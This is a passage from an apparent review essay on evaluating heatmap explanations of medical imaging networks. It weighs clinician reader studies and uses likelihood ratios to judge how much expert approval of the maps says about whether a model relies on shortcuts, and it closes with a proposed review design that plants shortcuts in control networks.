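The study cannot show whether the heatmaps made the radiographers more accurate. It had no independent diagnoses, so Rainey and colleagues used the radiographers' most common answer as the truth. That answer is a weak standard, because agreement on the six examinations that all 12 radiographers saw was only fair (kappa 0.228). If the network had correctly found a fracture that most of them missed, the finding would have counted as the network's error. The radiographers also only said whether they would change their minds, and they saw the heatmap and the network's answer in the same order every time.

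The results on trust are more informative. After each heatmap, the radiographers rated their trust in the system from 0 to 5. Trust was higher when the heatmap agreed with the areas they had marked (rank correlation 0.58) and, less strongly, when they agreed with the network's diagnosis (0.37). (Both figures are negative in the article because disagreement was coded as the higher value.) The two correlations are not strictly comparable, since one concerns single images and the other whole examinations.

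The radiographers' trust had no measurable relation to whether they would change their diagnosis, perhaps because so few would. Rainey and colleagues cite earlier work in which users found heatmaps confusing and switched decisions too often, while a simple answer improved their accuracy. They also cite studies in which inexperienced users were more likely to follow automated advice, so a heatmap could still influence a first-year doctor even if it had no effect on 12 experts.

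### How a credible map can make a wrong answer more persuasive

A heatmap can help a doctor even if it doesn't faithfully show what the network relied on. For example, a Guided Backpropagation map might draw the doctor's attention to a microaneurysm when the network used something else. A faithful heatmap can also be useless, such as one that colours the bone because the network measures only brightness.

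A plausible heatmap is not necessarily useful either. When a hip fracture is badly displaced, the surgeon will approve of a heatmap that marks it but would have made the same diagnosis without it. An implausible heatmap may be useful if colour on the wrong hip leads the surgeon to question a false alarm.

The danger is greatest when a wrong answer comes with a heatmap that looks right, as with all 19 errors of Jang's hip model. Suppose a doctor using such a system thinks its diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, then sees a heatmap on the femur. Such maps were equally common for right and wrong predictions, so the doctor's estimate should stay at 70%. But if the doctor assumes a good map is three times as likely when the diagnosis is right, the odds rise from 7:3 to 21:3, or 87.5%. The doctor may then skip a bone density scan that would have revealed an error.

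Rainey's trust ratings suggest that clinicians may well react this way. But trusting a system more doesn't necessarily mean accepting its errors, and the radiographers mostly kept to their own diagnoses.

Faithful maps carry the same risk. Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 photographs that the BagNet had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The boxes typically contained real abnormalities, such as microaneurysms or exudates, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis of retinopathy. A doctor who looked at one of these boxes would see exactly what the network had responded to and recognise it as a sign of the disease, but the box would not help the doctor decide whether it was enough for a diagnosis.

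A direct test of this risk would use many more wrong diagnoses than reader studies have so far. Researchers could show some clinicians a wrong diagnosis alone and others the same diagnosis with a credible heatmap, then count how many in each group accept it. They would also need to include enough correct diagnoses that the clinicians did not learn to distrust the system.

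## How much a small expert review should count

Testing whether heatmaps improve diagnoses takes many readers and many wrong predictions by the model. Asking a few clinicians whether some heatmaps look right is much easier, and developers still do it. In *PulmoX-Net*, for example, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a clinician review of Grad-CAM maps to their tests of a chest radiograph classifier, for "qualitative interpretability". The value of such a review depends mainly on how likely the clinicians were to approve a bad model's maps.

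### Six reviews compared

| Review | Reviewers | Images | Blinding | Control maps | Wrong predictions | Could a map fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin, heart risk | 3 ophthalmologists | 100 maps per prediction | Did not know the prediction | None known | Not separated | No, reviewers only described it |
| Singh, OCT | 14 eye clinicians, most outside the design process | 60 scans, 20 per disease | None known | None | Fewer than one expected | Only relative to other maps |
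| Cheng, hip fracture | 1 radiologist | 49, apparently all the detected fractures | None known | None | Apparently none | Yes, 2 of 49 did |
| Sato, hip fracture | 1 surgeon, apparently the lead author | 40 random correct predictions | None known | None, but 20 unbroken hips | Excluded | Yes, 1 of 40 did |
| Jang, osteoporosis | 2 surgeons, apparently both co-authors | All 101 test images | None reported | None | 19 | Hardly, and none did |
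| Maliagkani, OCT | 21 ophthalmologists, one apparently a co-author | 10 random scans, plus 20 for four reviewers | Shuffled, and reviewers did not know one method was new | None | Not stated | Yes, two of three methods averaged below the midpoint |

Every review has at least one serious gap. The hip osteoporosis study chose its images best, because the surgeons saw the whole test set, including the model's errors. But its reviewers were the least independent, and almost any heatmap could meet its criterion. The Google team blinded its reviewers well but did not ask them to judge anything.

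Maliagkani and colleagues, who had the largest panel, write that they chose scans to represent all six of the network's classes, but the diagnoses they list for the 30 scans cover only the five diseases. The specialists therefore never saw a heatmap of a healthy retina, which is where a method that only follows edges in the image would be easiest to detect.

### What an approval does to a belief

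Suppose the claim in question is that a model relies on signs of the disease and not on a shortcut. Clinicians then approve its heatmaps. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly this supports the claim:

likelihood ratio = P(approval if the claim is true) / P(approval if the claim is false)

odds after the review = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a reader is 50% confident in a claim, the odds are 1 to 1. If reviewers approve 95% of the time when the claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false, their approval multiplies those odds by 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, which raises the reader's confidence to 54%. In a more demanding review, where the two figures are 90% and 20%, approval multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises confidence to 82%.

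The demanding review is more persuasive even though its reviewers approve good models slightly less often. Its persuasiveness depends mostly on how rarely they approve bad models, and a developer who reports only the approval rate leaves that out.

The ratio for a rejection uses the chances of rejecting. It is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 for the lenient review and 0.10/0.80 = 0.125 for the demanding one.

| Belief before | Lenient review approves | Lenient review rejects | Demanding review approves | Demanding review rejects |
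|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 6% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 54% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 80% | 83% | 50% | 95% | 33% |

A lenient review is therefore not useless, because a rejection should worry the developer a good deal. It just hardly ever produces one.

These percentages are invented, and none of the six reviews provides the figures needed to replace them. Researchers have to show reviewers bad models to estimate how often they approve them. For the hip osteoporosis study, a ratio near 1.19 or lower seems realistic because the surgeons' criterion was so easy to meet.

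The ratio also depends on the heatmap method. If a method produces nearly the same map whatever the model's later layers have learned, clinicians will be about equally likely to approve the map for a sound model and for one whose later layers rely on a shortcut. The ratio is then close to 1, however careful the clinicians are, so there is reason to run the randomisation test before asking for anyone's opinion.

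An approval can even increase suspicion of a particular shortcut. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relies on the disease, a 25% chance that it relies on side markers and a 25% chance that it relies on exposure. Suppose also that reviewers would approve the maps 95% of the time in the first case, 20% in the second (because heat on a marker looks wrong) and 95% in the third (because the heat lies on the bone). An approval would then raise the chance that the model relies on exposure from 25% to about 31%.

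| The model relies on | Before | Chance of approval | Before × chance | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of disease | 50% | 95% | 0.475 | 62% |
| Side markers | 25% | 20% | 0.050 | 7% |
| Exposure | 25% | 95% | 0.238 | 31% |

The last column divides each product by their total, 0.763. The approval nearly rules out the markers, but it doesn't distinguish the disease from exposure, so both become more likely. Further approvals would not help, so the developer should next change the exposure of some images and see whether the diagnoses change.

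### Why 100 approved maps are not 100 pieces of evidence

Approvals of different maps are not independent evidence, because the same network and attribution method produced the maps and the same reviewers judged them. If each approval counted separately with a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, 100 of them would multiply to about 29 million. A developer who began with a 50% belief would then be practically certain after two surgeons had spent an afternoon reviewing maps.

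In a hypothetical group of ten models that rely on shortcuts, eight respond to exposure and always put the heat on the bone, while two respond to side markers and always put it on the marker. A map chosen at random from this group has an 80% chance of looking right. If a reviewer instead sees 100 maps from one randomly chosen model, the chance that they all look right is also 80%, because each model always puts the heat in the same place. If a sound model has a 95% chance of passing with all 100 maps, it is still 1.19 times as likely to pass as a model from this group.

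Reviewing more maps helps to find faults that appear only occasionally. If a shortcut spoils one map in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten random maps will all look fine, but only a 0.6% chance that 100 will. However, reviewing more maps cannot reveal a fault if every map looks right.

Ratings have the same problem. The 14 clinicians in the 2021 OCT study scored 780 heatmaps each, which makes 10,920 ratings. Some people give higher marks than others, so scores from one person resemble each other. If N is the total number of ratings, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person, the ratings are worth about as much as

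N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating the average score. With ρ = 0.1, that is 10,920/78.9, or about 138. If each person gave every map the same score, it would be 14. (This applies to the original scores, since the team later subtracted each clinician's average.) The formula also ignores the fact that the maps came from only 60 scans. And all the ratings concern a single trained network, so they cannot show whether clinicians would like the maps from a retrained one.

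The 870 ratings in the 2026 OCT study likewise came from 21 people rating heatmaps from one network on a total of 30 scans. Four of the 21 supplied all 240 ratings of the extra scans. Maliagkani and colleagues report no significant pairwise differences between methods for these four, but the exact form of their test could not have found any with so few raters. Even if all four preferred the same method, the two-sided p-value could not fall below 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

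### What small numbers leave open

Even if the images were a fair random sample, a perfect score on a few of them would leave room for failures. If the true approval rate is p, the chance of 20 approvals out of 20 is p²⁰. The usual 95% interval extends down to the value of p for which this chance is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/20) = 0.83

So even with Sato's 20 matching fracture maps, the heatmap method could still miss the fracture in one case out of six. The same exact statistical method gives these intervals for the other bone reviews.

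| Result | Observed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sato, heat on the fracture, 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| Sato, heat away from the fracture areas in unbroken hips, 19 of 20 | 95% | 75% to 99.9% |
| Cheng, heat on the fracture, 47 of 49 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| Jang, map approved, 101 of 101 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

The approvals in Seoul are the weakest evidence in the table, even though their interval is the narrowest. The interval only describes how often these two surgeons would approve this network's maps of similar images. A larger sample would narrow it but would not make the surgeons' criterion any harder to meet.

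### Right and wrong predictions in the hip study

In the hip osteoporosis study, the surgeons approved every map, so the ratio for the claim that a particular prediction is right was 1. But that estimate is based on only 19 wrong predictions.

The surgeons rejected none of the 19 maps for wrong predictions. If their true rejection rate for such maps were r, the chance of this result would be (1 − r)¹⁹, which falls to 5% when r is about 15%. That is the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval. If the surgeons would approve every map for a correct prediction but only 85% of those for wrong ones, approval would be 1/0.85 = 1.18 times as likely when the prediction was correct. The network was right 81% of the time, and an approval would raise the chance that a prediction was right to 83%. Even on this favourable assumption, a doctor would gain almost nothing from an approved map.

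The second hospital's results strengthen this conclusion, since Jang and colleagues also describe the maps for its 33 errors as appropriate. With no maps rejected across 52 errors, the upper limit falls to about 6%, although they do not identify who judged the second set.

Tests on other medical images have had similar results. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite their earlier tests of many heatmap methods on MRI scans of brain tumours and knee lesions. They measured plausibility by how much of the heat fell inside the lesion that experts had outlined, and found no statistical difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions. They also cite their study of brain tumour grading, in which plausibility had a low to moderate correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability that the network gave to the true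 answer. The two findings do not fully agree. They suggest that plausible maps sometimes accompany better predictions, but not reliably enough for a doctor to use them to spot errors.

### How a review can favour approval

Developers can make a review uninformative simply by choosing which maps to show. Suppose that only 30% of a bad model's maps look right, compared with 95% of a good model's. If a developer shows four random maps, all four look right with a chance of 0.3⁴ = 0.8% for the bad model and 0.95⁴ = 81% for the good one, a ratio of about 100. If the developer instead picks the best four out of 20, the bad model supplies four good-looking maps 89% of the time and the good model practically always does. The ratio falls to 1.1. (Both calculations assume that each map looks right or wrong independently.)

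Leaving out findings that a network missed has a similar but milder effect, as in the chest radiograph study by Chapagai and colleagues.

Reviewers may also know which answer the map should support. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, warn that people cannot tell by looking at an odd map whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A reviewer who expects a good map can therefore blame the method for a bad one and keep trusting the model.

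Jin, Li and Hamarneh reanalysed an experiment that gives some evidence that an AI's displayed answer affects how clinicians rate its heatmap. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone and then with the AI's answer and heatmap. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI's and 3.82 when it did not.

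Jin, Li and Hamarneh conclude that plausible maps make doctors more likely to accept the AI's answer. That may be true, but a doctor's opinion of the answer could also affect how they rate the map. A surgeon who had already rejected the diagnosis had good reason to say that the map did not match their judgement. The reanalysis accounted for how easy each scan was, but not for whether the surgeon had reached the same diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. Whichever explanation is right, a rating of the map is partly a rating of the diagnosis, and hiding the diagnosis from reviewers would prevent this.

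When a model's developers review its maps, they have an interest in the result, and they may know how the method tends to behave. The effect of this on the bone reviews can't be measured, because nobody outside the teams judged the same maps. In the screening stage of the 2026 OCT study, an AI specialist from the team scored the team's winning method slightly lower than an ophthalmologist from outside the team did. Their average scores over all 12 kinds of map were almost identical. These scores show no sign of favouritism, but they come from only one person on each side, and Maliagkani and colleagues acknowledge that the screening had no formal blinding.

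Hindsight is a related problem. Once a surgeon has seen the neck of the femur highlighted, they can easily think of a reason why the network should use that area. None of the six reviews measured the size of this effect. The radiographers in the study by Rainey and colleagues, who rejected almost half of the maps, had marked the abnormal areas first. This takes little effort and leaves less room for reinterpretation.

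### Whether plausibility should count at all

Plausibility is a popular way to judge explanations. In their review, Nauta and colleagues found 181 papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, and 68 of them used plausibility. Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that researchers should stop using plausibility to choose or improve explanation methods.

Their main argument is that experts' explanations are the wrong standard. An expert's diagnosis is a reasonable standard for a network's classification of a scan, but the correct explanation of that classification is how the network reached it, which the expert does not know.

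Jin, Li and Hamarneh add a mathematical argument about teamwork. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a doctor 70%, and the doctor accepts an answer whenever its map looks plausible. If 90% of the maps look plausible whether the answer is right or wrong, the team's accuracy is

0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79%

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can never exceed the better one. If instead 90% of the maps look plausible for right answers but only 30% for wrong ones, the doctor steps in unnecessarily on 8% of all cases and usefully on 14%. If the doctor is right on 70% of both kinds of case, the team reaches 72% + 0.7 × 22% = 87%, better than either alone. The team therefore benefits when maps look more plausible for right answers than for wrong ones, while making all maps more plausible could lower its accuracy.

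Jin, Li and Hamarneh also compared 16 heatmap methods on brain tumour scans and found that the methods with more plausible maps on average also produced more plausible maps for wrong answers. This is largely to be expected, since a method that makes all its maps more plausible does so for errors too. Still, it suggests that choosing the method experts like best did not select for maps that reveal errors. They acknowledge that the methods also differed in faithfulness.

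Others doubt that medicine should rely on such explanations at all. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorously testing the model itself, on its developers' data and on outside data, and caution against requiring explainability. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) give a similar warning about explanations added after a black-box model is trained.

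The hip osteoporosis study supports this advice, because testing at a second hospital revealed a weakness that the heatmaps did not. But outside testing can also miss a shortcut if it works at both hospitals. Emergency departments in many hospitals may have their own scanners, so a fracture network that used the scanner to recognise urgent cases could do well at several hospitals. Badgeley and colleagues exposed this kind of reliance by matching patients.

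Defenders of plausibility usually make more modest claims for it than critics assume. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps plausibility as one of several aims because explanations that fit human knowledge are easier to accept and interpret. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) calls plausibility a prerequisite for an intelligible explanation, but also requires a minimum level of faithfulness for an explanation to be useful.

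Jin, Li and Hamarneh dispute that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and they give a counterexample. A network recognises a bee in a photograph by the flower beside it. A heatmap that highlights only the flower is confusing, but if the system adds text naming the flower as its evidence, people understand the mistake at once. The example also partly supports the view they dispute, because most clinicians see only the heatmap, with no text to explain an odd one.

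A perturbation test can show that a network depends on the tissue around the optic disc, but an ophthalmologist has to judge whether that tissue carries signs of glaucoma. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* says clinicians are well placed to notice when a model relies on anatomically implausible features, but warns that a convincing map proves nothing.

The two sides are closer than they appear in this exchange. Jin, Li and Hamarneh consider experiments with people the gold standard for measuring an explanation's usefulness, and accept plausibility as an intermediate step if researchers check that it tracks correct decisions or real biases. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, tried to combine the approaches for a muscle disease. They compared heatmaps with experts' outlines, deleted highlighted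 regions, and asked seven radiologists to mark the same scans and comment on the maps. They found persistent gaps in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. Only five scans in their muscle data had outlines, so they also had to use breast ultrasound images to measure overlap.

The critics are right that clinicians' approval should not decide which explanation method to use. It can still count as evidence about a model, provided the method has passed faithfulness tests and the reviewers would probably have rejected a bad model.

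### What guidelines and regulators ask for in 2026

Regulators mostly ask for information about the system and do not require a heatmap. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, published in August 2026, describes the rules. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still oversees software that analyses medical images, whatever explanations the software offers. In 2021 and 2024, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published joint, non-binding principles that ask developers to explain a product's intended use, performance, limitations and data.

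The European Union's AI Act classifies many medical devices that use AI as high-risk. Providers of these devices will have to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and supply instructions on limitations, performance and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. The Act's individual right to an explanation of a decision does not apply to medical devices.

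None of the rules described in the review sets out how clinicians should test a heatmap. According to the review, there is also no universally accepted standard for the quality of an explanation, so two companies can both advertise explainable products with no meaningful way to compare them.

Maliagkani and colleagues list several reporting guidelines written by researchers, including CLAIM for studies of AI in medical imaging, DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluation and FUTURE-AI for trustworthy systems in health care. They say the guidelines emphasise transparency, clinical plausibility and human-centred evaluation. A 2025 checklist, CLIX-M, is specifically for evaluating explanations in clinical decision support. The six reviews show that "clinicians found the maps plausible" can describe very different procedures, so a useful report would cover at least the points in the first table.

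### A review that could fail

The study by Adebayo and colleagues is a good starting point because they knew which of their networks relied on a planted shortcut. In an earlier experiment, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), the same group showed 54 people heatmaps from five versions of a dog classifier and asked whether each version was ready to sell. People in both experiments judged whole models, which avoids counting every heatmap as separate evidence.

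The developer of a hypothetical hip fracture network could start a similar review by training 20 more networks of the same type. Ten would be trained on data in which neither side markers nor exposure predict a fracture, five on data in which one style of marker appears only on fracture images, and five on data in which the fracture images are slightly darker. The developer would then add the marker to some test images and darken others to confirm that the last ten networks depend on these shortcuts.

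Six orthopaedic surgeons from other hospitals review the heatmaps. On each plain radiograph, they first mark any place that would support a diagnosis of fracture. They then see the heatmap and accept it if the hottest region lies on a marked place. They do not know which network produced the heatmap or whether the patient had a fracture. Before the review, the developer sets a rule that a network passes if the surgeons accept at least 80% of its heatmaps for correctly detected fractures.

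The surgeons see 20 such maps from each of the 20 extra networks and 60 from the network under test. They also see 40 maps from its false alarms and 60 control maps from networks with random weights. The developer draws all the images at random. As Adebayo and colleagues advise, the images for the shortcut networks contain the planted shortcut, and the maps explain the diagnosis it favours. The other images contain the same markers and range of exposures, so that these features don't reveal which maps come from the shortcut networks. The total is 560 maps, fewer than the 780 that each clinician scored in the 2021 OCT study.

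Suppose the results are these.

| What the surgeons judged | Result |
|---|---|
| Control maps from random networks | 9 of 60 accepted (15%) |
| Networks without a planted shortcut | 9 of 10 pass |
| Networks that use the marker | 0 of 5 pass |
| Networks that use exposure | 2 of 5 pass |
| Tested network, real fractures | 54 of 60 accepted (90%), so it passes |
| Tested network, false alarms | 24 of 40 accepted (60%) |

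The surgeons' responses to the control maps show that they were willing to reject maps. Sound networks pass 90% of the time and shortcut networks 20% of the time, so a sound network is 4.5 times as likely to pass. The tested network passed, which raises a 50% belief that it is sound to 82%. A fail would have lowered that belief to 11%.

These figures are rough because each group has only ten networks. An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 16, which corresponds to a belief between 56% and 94%. Training more networks would narrow the interval much more than showing more maps from the same networks.

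The review also detects the marker shortcut better than the exposure shortcut. No marker network passed, but two of the five exposure networks did, so the ratio against exposure alone is only 0.90/0.40 = 2.25. The developer should test for the exposure shortcut by altering the images.

The surgeons accepted 90% of the maps for real fractures and 60% of those for false alarms. If 80% of the network's fracture diagnoses are right overall, then 86% of those with accepted maps are right, compared with 50% of those with rejected maps. A rejected map would therefore be a good reason to check the scan again, but an accepted one would add little evidence that the diagnosis is right.

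Such a review has limits. It covers only the shortcuts that the developer thought to plant, and a network trained without them may still have learned another. Planted shortcuts may also be cruder and easier to spot than natural ones, which would make the ratio too high. The 50% starting point is also arbitrary. A developer should base it on how the network performs at other hospitals and on matched patients. If it performs poorly there, it may still be more likely than not to rely on a shortcut, even after a review with a ratio of 4.5.
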